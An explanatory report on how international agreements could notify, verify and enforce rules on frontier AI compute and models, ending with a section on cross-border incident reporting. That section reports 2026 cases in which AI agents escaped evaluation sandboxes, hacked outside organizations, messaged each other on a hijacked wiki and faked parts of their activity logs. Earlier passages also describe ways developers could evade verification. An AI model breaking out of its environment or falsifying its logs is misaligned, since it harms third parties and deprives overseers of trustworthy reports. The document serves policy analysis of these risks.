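# International monitoring of frontier AI: notification, verification and enforcement

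## What international monitoring would watch, and the four things it must check

International monitoring of frontier AI is a proposed system in which states would report what their developers do with the most capable general-purpose AI models, let others check those reports, and face consequences for breaking agreed rules. It is usually compared to nuclear safeguards. No such system exists yet, and international proposals remain at a conceptual or early negotiating stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

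Suppose several states agreed that before anyone deploys a new frontier model on a large scale, evaluators must test how far it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The states could not confirm each other's compliance just by testing the AI products on the market. A developer could run an untested model out of public view, for its own research or for a government's cyber operations. It could also recognize the inspectors' questions and route them to a safer model.

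States need to know whether compliance can be checked before they sign an agreement, because a state that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals and still face the dangers their models create. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites his reply as a sign of how contested one-sided restraint is. In arms control, too, states have sometimes insisted on verification before agreeing to a treaty, though not always. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), states refused to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification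 protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Few governments are likely to be as unconcerned about secret violations of an agreement on frontier AI.

### Models, chips and data centers

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. Software feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that shapes how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and doesn't change the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

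Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and "compute" means the amount of this work or the capacity to do it. AI chips are processors that do this arithmetic in bulk. Developers install thousands of them in data centers, which are buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems, and link them so that they can work on one model together. Inference is easier than training to spread across small sites, but training might become easier to spread too. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers can train a large model across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. Google has already trained versions of its Gemini model across more than one data center.

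### Why most proposals start from the chips

A model is made from data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them in seconds, and nobody can show convincingly that no copy exists.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that monitors could watch by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how large their physical footprint is. AI chips do fairly well on both criteria. Electricity has a large footprint, but everyone uses it, so inspectors who tried to account for all of it would have to examine a great deal of unrelated activity. Algorithms for frontier models are specialized but have almost no footprint. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that governments can withhold chips,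 which they cannot do with an idea once it has spread, and that a single company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

Outsiders can also count chips, and already do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million more to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. That is a good result for people working without inspectors or legal powers, but the count could still miss enough chips for a serious training run, since ten thousand would be enough and are only about 0.05% of the total.

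Monitoring only the famous companies would also miss much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably accounted for under half.

A monitoring system built entirely on chips faces two objections. First, compute has far more innocent uses than fissile material, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, so a verifier can tell little about whether anyone is breaking a rule from who holds the chips, and must also learn something about what the chips do. Second, compute is only one source of progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that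 used less computing capacity than eight H100s, the Nvidia chips researchers use as a yardstick. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group pushing the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

Better algorithms and cheaper chips also keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability. Baker and colleagues concede that monitoring cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They think it should oversee models at or near the frontier, so that governments understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. This seems the most defensible case for monitoring compute, and it is more modest than the nuclear comparison suggests.

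### Counting compute

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the standard formula for the compute of a training run:

$$C = N \times H \times U \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $H$ the top speed of one chip in operations per second, $U$ the utilization (the fraction of that top speed which the chips actually reach) and $L$ the length of the run in seconds. Take 10,000 chips with a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, which is about what an H100 manages with 16-bit numbers. Let them run at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

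$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

For scale, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. The largest run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which would take the 10,000 chips in the example four years. Newer models have probably used more, since training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

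Inspectors can easily measure two of the four quantities, the number of chips and how long a cluster runs. Top speed is a little harder to establish because it depends on the number format. A chip does roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Utilization is the least certain. The Joint Research Centre gives a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Across the wider range, the same 10,000 chips running for 90 days yield anything from $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

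A second method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training data, so it doesn't require knowing utilization. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights in active use times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. In a comparison of 23 estimates made both ways, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A large gap between them would be a reason to ask questions. The Joint Research Centre still prefers the chip-based count for regulation, because the second method requires developers to disclose model and data size, which they tend to regard as more sensitive than chip utilization.

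### From declaration to enforcement

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it complies, and the verifier is the party that checks. A prover may be a company or a state, and in a treaty between rivals each state would be both prover and verifier.

Owners and users of large clusters would first confidentially declare which clusters they own and what they use them for. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Declarations of use would cover the model's weights, its training data and code, records of how people used it, and technical traces such as intermediate results. The verifier would then check at regular intervals that the declarations are correct and complete. These two tests come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

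Enforcement follows if the checks reveal a breach, and a different body may well be responsible for it. The IAEA decides whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct, but it mostly leaves punishment to states, chiefly by reporting to the UN Security Council. An agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, so that a prover could not avoid enforcement by refusing.

Reliable verification does not make up for a badly chosen rule. A model could be dangerous even if a verifier proved that its training stayed under a compute limit.

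### The four checks

Baker and colleagues split the verifier's work into four questions. Each closes off a different way of cheating on the testing rule above.

1. Are the declared uses real? A developer might declare that its cluster spent the spring on weather simulation when it was training a language model. The verifier needs evidence that the declared computation produced the declared result.
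2. Do the declared uses obey the rule? A declaration can be perfectly honest and still describe a violation, such as a model that went into service without its test. The developer may be hoping that nobody notices.
3. Are declared data centers hiding other uses? Suppose the owner of the 10,000 chips declares a 90-day run at 20% utilization, a low figure but within the ordinary range, while the chips really ran at 40%. Half of the work is then missing from the declaration. That half comes to about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, enough to train a second model above the EU's line.
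4. Are there undeclared data centers? The most careful audit of known sites reveals nothing about a building that is on no list.

If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, then nobody within the agreement has used large-scale compute to break the rule. In practice each answer is uncertain, and the system is only as reliable as its weakest check, because a violator needs only one way through and will pick the easiest. If three of the checks would each catch a violation nine times in ten, but the search for undeclared sites would succeed only three times in ten, a rational violator would build an undeclared site and be caught three times in ten.

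(There is a wrinkle. A violator could also do half of a forbidden run in unlogged hours at a known site and the other half at a hidden one, staying below what either check would notice. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin for this, for example setting the limit for each check at half the limit in the agreement.)

Some rules don't require all four checks. To enforce a cap on how many chips a state may own, the verifier can ignore what the chips do and look only for undeclared clusters. For a promise to run a particular computation, such as one to give other countries access to a named model, the verifier needs to check only that the declared use is real.

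Other researchers have also used this breakdown. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, design a device for the links between a data center and the outside world, to help show that declared uses are real and that nothing else is running. They do not cover the search for undeclared data centers, which may be where the system is weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on controlling facilities already being monitored than on hidden ones. Yet in their analysis, finding hidden capacity is the first task to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) also treats undeclared facilities as a critical challenge and examines whether a state could put them on the seabed.

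### Proving that something did not happen

Two of the four questions require proof that something is absent, which is harder to provide than proof that something is present. A state can show that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but it has no equivalent way to show that it has no secret model. Even if it opens one laboratory after another, a suspicious rival can always suppose that the forbidden work is going on somewhere else.

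Harack and colleagues describe three ways that verifiers deal with what a state might be hiding. Inspectors begin with declarations, because these are limited in number and make concrete, testable claims. In parallel, intelligence services and others look for omissions, and the risk of exposure deters some cheating. The third method relies on compute being finite. Chips that the verifier has accounted for can't also be doing hidden work, so the verifier only has to ask what the remaining chips could be doing.

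Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and the verifier has accounted for 97,000 of them. At the speed and utilization of the earlier example, the other 3,000 could do at most about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in 90 days. This limits how much hidden computation the state could have done, but doesn't prove that the state is complying. The limit rises with time, to nearly $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP after a year, so the verifier has to repeat the accounting. The calculation also assumes that the total of 100,000 is right. Secret chip production would make it misleading, although a state that spends its money and engineers on known production has fewer resources left for a secret line.

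### What the proof gives away

The evidence that would convince a verifier is often evidence that the prover has good reason to keep private. Arms control specialists call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. Offensive and defensive biological weapons work are so hard to tell apart that effective inspection would have required collecting information, including trade secrets, across the civilian biotechnology industry. Harack and colleagues count this among the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol.

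In AI the problem is acute for declarations of use, because they contain the product, the model's weights. An inspector who left with a copy would have something the developer spent heavily to make, and a rival state could run it the same day. The problem is less severe for declarations of ownership. An enemy could still use them as a list of targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Armed forces that come to depend on AI chips may be less willing to reveal where they keep them.

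The severity of the conflict depends largely on how much irrelevant information a check reveals along with the relevant part. A check that reveals only whether the prover complied poses little risk. Most technical proposals therefore try to let a lot of data into a sealed computation and very little out. One way to do this is confidential computing, a chip feature that lets agreed programs process data that neither the machine's owner nor the other parties can read. Another is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure together. In either case, the verifier would ideally receive only a pass or fail, which is a single bit, whereas copying a large model might take terabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could be too much, because an algorithm might fit in them.

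It is unclear whether such a seal would hold against a determined government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that today's confidential computing is secure against everything a state could try. Harack and colleagues think serious effort could make rules on data-center computing verifiable within a few years. In the Board's brief, the lowest estimates for developing verification hardware that rival states could rely on are two years and tens of millions of dollars, while some experts consider it impossible.

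## Notifying authorities of models and computing power

Before inspectors can check a declaration, someone must be required to make it. Laws and proposals include up to four kinds of declaration, covering a training run, a model about to go into service, a cluster of AI chips, and the work the cluster does. A developer knows what it trained and how, while a data-center owner knows how many chips it has and who rents them, so it helps if both report. For example, if a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, both should report 900,000 chip-days. If one reports only 450,000, the authority has reason to ask why.

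Notice before training gives the authority time to arrange tests or object, but the developer has to reveal its plans and can only estimate how much compute it will use. Notice after training is more accurate but may come too late. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What a useful declaration contains

| Declaration | When to file | Useful fields | What the filer wants to protect |
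|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Before the start, with corrections at the end | Developer, site, chip type and number, dates, expected FLOP, training methods | Methods, code and data; to a lesser degree, the size of the run |
| Model | Before release or large-scale internal use | Total training compute, any parent model, test results, form of release | Architecture, launch date, unflattering test results |
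| Chip cluster | On installation, then at intervals | Owner, location, chip types and quantities, serial numbers, network links | Location and expansion plans |
| Use of a cluster | At intervals | Chip-hours spent on training, inference and other work; customer for each large job | Customers' names and workloads |

Developers can disclose much of this information without revealing much about how a model works. This is true of the inputs to the chip-based compute formula, but not of code, data or architecture.

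Developers could routinely report the information that is easy to report and keep the sensitive information ready for inspection. EU law takes a similar approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep a file on a model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, on request.

### The European Union's rule

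The main notification rule in force is in the EU's AI Act. It applies to "providers", meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model has to document it. If training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

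The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to give notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Take the earlier example of 10,000 chips that perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days. The run passes $10^{25}$ FLOP on day 29, so a developer that had not foreseen this would have until day 43. But a developer that books a cluster for 90 days knows roughly how much compute the run will use, so its two weeks start when it settles the plan, perhaps before training begins. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, likewise notes that developers allocate compute in advance, and adds that early notice matters most for open-source releases.

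The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. In the same document, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, for instance because it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, which is day 29 in the example, so a provider that ignores them while it waits takes a risk. The article does not require the provider to stop training or ask permission.

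The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can do the same when a provider fails to notify it of a model. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change this procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists changes to Articles 50 and 56 but none to the articles between them, which cover classification and notice. The amendments postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, but the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), and the Commission has been able to enforce it, including through fines, since 2 August 2026.

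Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the duty works. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets, but none appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission reports that its AI Office has received information from providers since 2025. But *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one of the office's officials complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

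Providers must separately publish a summary of the content they trained each model on, which gives a rough idea of compliance because anyone can check whether the summary exists. A few days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and estimated, in a preliminary analysis, that about 20 more should have been published. If a third of these public documents are missing, an authority should not assume that the confidential filings it receives are complete.

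The larger gap concerns models that never reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that uses a new model only to speed up its own research could still argue that it has nothing to notify, even though an agreement on testing would need to cover untested internal models.

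### Filing duties in China and the United States

In China, whether a company must file depends on the kind of service it offers, not on how much compute it uses. The interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its public service could sway opinion or mobilize people. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A modest public chatbot may therefore need a filing even though a much stronger model used only inside a laboratory does not.

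The United States briefly had a reporting requirement closer to what an international system would need. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP. It also required them to report the location and total capacity of any cluster able to perform $10^{20}$ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

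California's SB 53, signed that September, also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. It requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. This requirement covers some of the models that the European and Chinese rules can miss. None of the three rules creates a register of chip owners.

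### Registration in international proposals

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023), a series of meetings between AI scientists from China and Western countries, called for a broader register. Governments would register anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above some level of capability, including copies and modified versions of open-source models. They would also monitor large data centers. Taken literally, the registration requirement covers everyone who downloads a sufficiently capable open-weight model, and it is difficult to see how any authority would find them all.

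A year later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) assigned the register to national safety authorities, with an international body to bring them together and set minimum standards. It expressed hope that states might eventually be able to verify each other's declarations of significant training runs. Neither statement gives a number for the threshold. The statements show that some Chinese scientists support registration, although these scientists don't speak for their government.

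Draft treaties are more specific. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A much stricter and more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would set these limits:

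- States would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP.
- They would ban further training of an existing model ("post-training") above $10^{23}$ FLOP.
- They would report any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP before it starts, along with all its code and data and an estimate of its compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, on site.
- They would place every cluster with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility.

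Each state would have 120 days to hand over a register of these clusters, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that states could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken. To protect the code and data, the draft would give officials only supervised, logged access and forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices away.

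Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits, and their arithmetic is right. An H100 performs about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilization, 16 of them reach the reporting threshold in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 7.3 \text{ days}$$

and the $10^{24}$ FLOP ban in two years. They conclude that someone with an undeclared cluster could do a reportable run but would find a forbidden one impractical. That is true of training from scratch. But the same cluster would reach the $10^{23}$ FLOP limit on post-training in 73 days. A patient group could therefore take a strong open-weight model and train it past the legal limit on chips that nobody had to declare.

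### How a lower limit multiplies the parties covered

Each tenfold cut in the limit also cuts the cost of the chips needed to exceed it tenfold. The table assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, as in the 90-day example, and uses Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025.

| Training compute | What the threshold triggers | H100s needed for 90 days | Price of the chips |
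|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | California's frontier rules | 32,000 | $1 billion |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission | 3,200 | $100 million |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | MIRI's ban on training | 320 | $10 million |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | EU documentation; MIRI's ban on post-training | 32 | $1 million |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | MIRI's advance report and approval | 4 | $100,000 |

Only large companies and governments can afford the top two rows. The bottom row covers university departments and small startups, and renting the chips costs much less than buying them. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. They include DeepSeek-V3, at about $3 \times 10^{24}$, which would be illegal to train under the MIRI draft but falls below the EU's notification threshold.

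The number of clusters could grow even faster. The 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count could form at most about 2,000 clusters of 10,000 chips, or nearly 1.2 million clusters of 17, the smallest number of H100s that exceeds MIRI's limit. The true number is far lower because most chips sit in large data centers, but even three standard eight-chip servers in one building would have to be declared. Scher and colleagues admit that a 16-chip limit is challenging to enforce. They suggest the alternative of starting with clusters of more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, then those of more than 10,000 in the next 30, but warn that a slower schedule gives states more chances to hide chips.

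### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

To put a number on algorithmic progress, Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues, published in 2024, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability takes $C_0$ today, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

The EU's $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold dates from 2023. At the estimated threefold annual improvement, a capability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP then would take $10^{25}/27$, or about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, three years later. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need 26 hours of training instead of 29 days. The estimate is more than two years old, so the current rate may be different, but the same capability would still take only $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at a twofold annual improvement and $8 \times 10^{22}$ at a fivefold one, both far below the threshold.

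Progress is also uneven from year to year. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer design that most language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Another such invention could make a threshold obsolete with little warning.

Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for the MIRI draft than for the EU's rule because the draft's limits are meant to hold for decades. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep monitoring the same capabilities. They would then be monitoring individual chips, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, which is probably its most contentious provision.

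Developers can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, because the small model's own training may take very little compute. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU's guidelines also count the compute that went into the larger model. This works when one company makes both models, but a company that trains on answers bought from a rival's public service may not know how much compute the rival used.

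The rules are more lenient for fine-tuning. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, a third is about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than a hundred times MIRI's limit on post-training.

More computing at inference can also make up for less training. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries it a hundred times and picks the best answer, can do better than its training compute would suggest, and none of the extra compute counts toward a training threshold. Scher and colleagues name OpenAI's o-series models as the start of this trend and list it among the developments that could weaken their agreement. Declarations of chip ownership and use are less affected, because heavy inference needs chips too.

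### Revising the threshold or replacing it

The simplest response is to revise the threshold regularly. Article 51 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) obliges the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission has been slow to do so. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would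 lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

The delay is partly due to disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany want a higher one to spare their own companies, while algorithmic progress seems to call for a lower one. The right choice depends on the purpose of the rule. A regulator that wants to keep monitoring only the frontier would raise the threshold about as fast as the largest training runs grow, roughly fivefold a year, while one that wants to keep monitoring a particular dangerous capability would lower it threefold a year. After three years, a threshold that started at $10^{25}$ FLOP would be $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ under the first policy and $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ under the second, more than 3,000 times lower, so no single threshold can serve both purposes. The first policy seems more realistic for an international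 system because it keeps the number of parties small and fits the modest aim that Baker and colleagues set for monitoring.

Capability triggers avoid the problem because they depend on what a model can do. The 2024 IDAIS statement proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be close to doing something unacceptable and its developer must give stronger proof of safety. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to set limits by capability, but they object that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a capability trigger cannot produce advance notice. It also relies on the developer to test honestly. Compute is therefore the better trigger for the first notice, and test results are the better trigger for the duties that follow.

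The EU's power to designate models below the threshold could combine the two, provided the Commission has usable criteria. An internal note from early 2026 listed the review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

A third option is to regulate the developer. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) raises this possibility after noting that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) undermine compute thresholds. A company that spends, say, a billion dollars a year on AI research would have to declare all its significant models, including distilled and internal ones, however little compute each took. Spending is a better test than revenue because a well-funded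 laboratory may have sold nothing yet. Either test would miss a small group with a very efficient method, and companies could split themselves up to stay below the limit. Government laboratories have no revenue and may keep their budgets secret, so the state would have to declare their work. The MIRI draft requires this, applying the same reporting duty to a state's own training runs as to those of its companies.

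## Reporting serious incidents across borders

Developers' declarations cover what they intend to do with a model, but authorities also need to hear about accidental harm. Authorities in other countries need to hear about it too, because an AI system can reach computers abroad within seconds. Reporting an incident involves six steps. The developer detects the event, decides whether it qualifies for reporting, sends a first notice and follows up with updates. The authority that receives the report then warns other states and publishes the lessons. States already have similar systems for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and both have failed at some of these steps.

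### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had got out of test environments and into other organizations' computers. The best-known victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the attackers were its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they had gone looking for the answers.

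This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that the company's models had entered the systems of three outside organizations, the earliest in April. The review missed a fourth case, from January, which came to light later, according to Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident*.

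Two more OpenAI cases involved systems in other countries. An agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government portal for health statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how agents also took over a dormant German wiki and left each other messages there.

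| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | Whom the developer told | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | July, after Hugging Face had noticed | Hugging Face, law enforcement, European Commission | None in California; disputed in the EU |
| Anthropic, three organizations | April onward | 24 July | The organizations, from 27 July; European Commission | None in California; disputed in the EU |
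| OpenAI, Australian portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September | No dedicated AI law in Australia |
| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | Not public | European Commission, on an undisclosed date | EU AI Act, Article 55 |

The evidence on whether the companies notified regulators is more limited. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official, who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed Brussels before going public. Neither OpenAI's statement of 21 July nor Anthropic's account mentions a regulator.

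### Detection

Reporting deadlines usually start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so they do little to speed up discovery. In the Australian case, 54 days passed between the break-in and the date by which OpenAI had recorded it internally. OpenAI had also seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so those cases would probably have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not looked.

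Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had found all three cases by the following day. The evidence had been in its files for up to three months. This is probably the best argument for sharing incident reports quickly, since developers can learn from one another's reports what to search for. An international rule could require every frontier developer to keep records of its test runs and to search them within, say, two weeks of learning about a new type of incident. Such a search can miss things, as the January case shows.

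Outsiders are less able to make up for a missing report on an AI incident than on a nuclear accident. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. Radioactive material drifts across borders, and its composition and the wind give clues to its source. By contrast, Hugging Face could see that an AI agent was attacking it, but establishing whose agent it was took an investigation by OpenAI itself.

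### Deciding whether an incident counts

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an AI system's malfunction, or another event, that leads directly or indirectly to one of four outcomes, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Computer break-ins are not on the list. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets a deadline for reporting "serious" cybersecurity breaches, but developers still have to judge how bad a breach must be to qualify.

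The Australian case shows how hard that judgment can be. The agent saw aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). A developer could reasonably conclude that such a break-in falls short of "serious harm", but most governments would want to know that an agent had hacked into a state computer without being asked to.

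Another difficulty is that the Act excludes unreleased research models. The Hugging Face intrusion involved two models, and Axios reports that the main driver was an internal research model, which the reporting duty may therefore not have covered. Lawyers dispute the point, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission could open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

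California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, with four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's analysis describes a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

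An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told lawmakers on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That is debatable. About 700 agents joined the attack, and the research nonprofit METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the faking arguably counts as deception outside an evaluation meant to elicit deception. A prosecutor would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

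New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has a much shorter reporting deadline than California's law. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's approach more closely, so the shorter deadline may not help with incidents like these.

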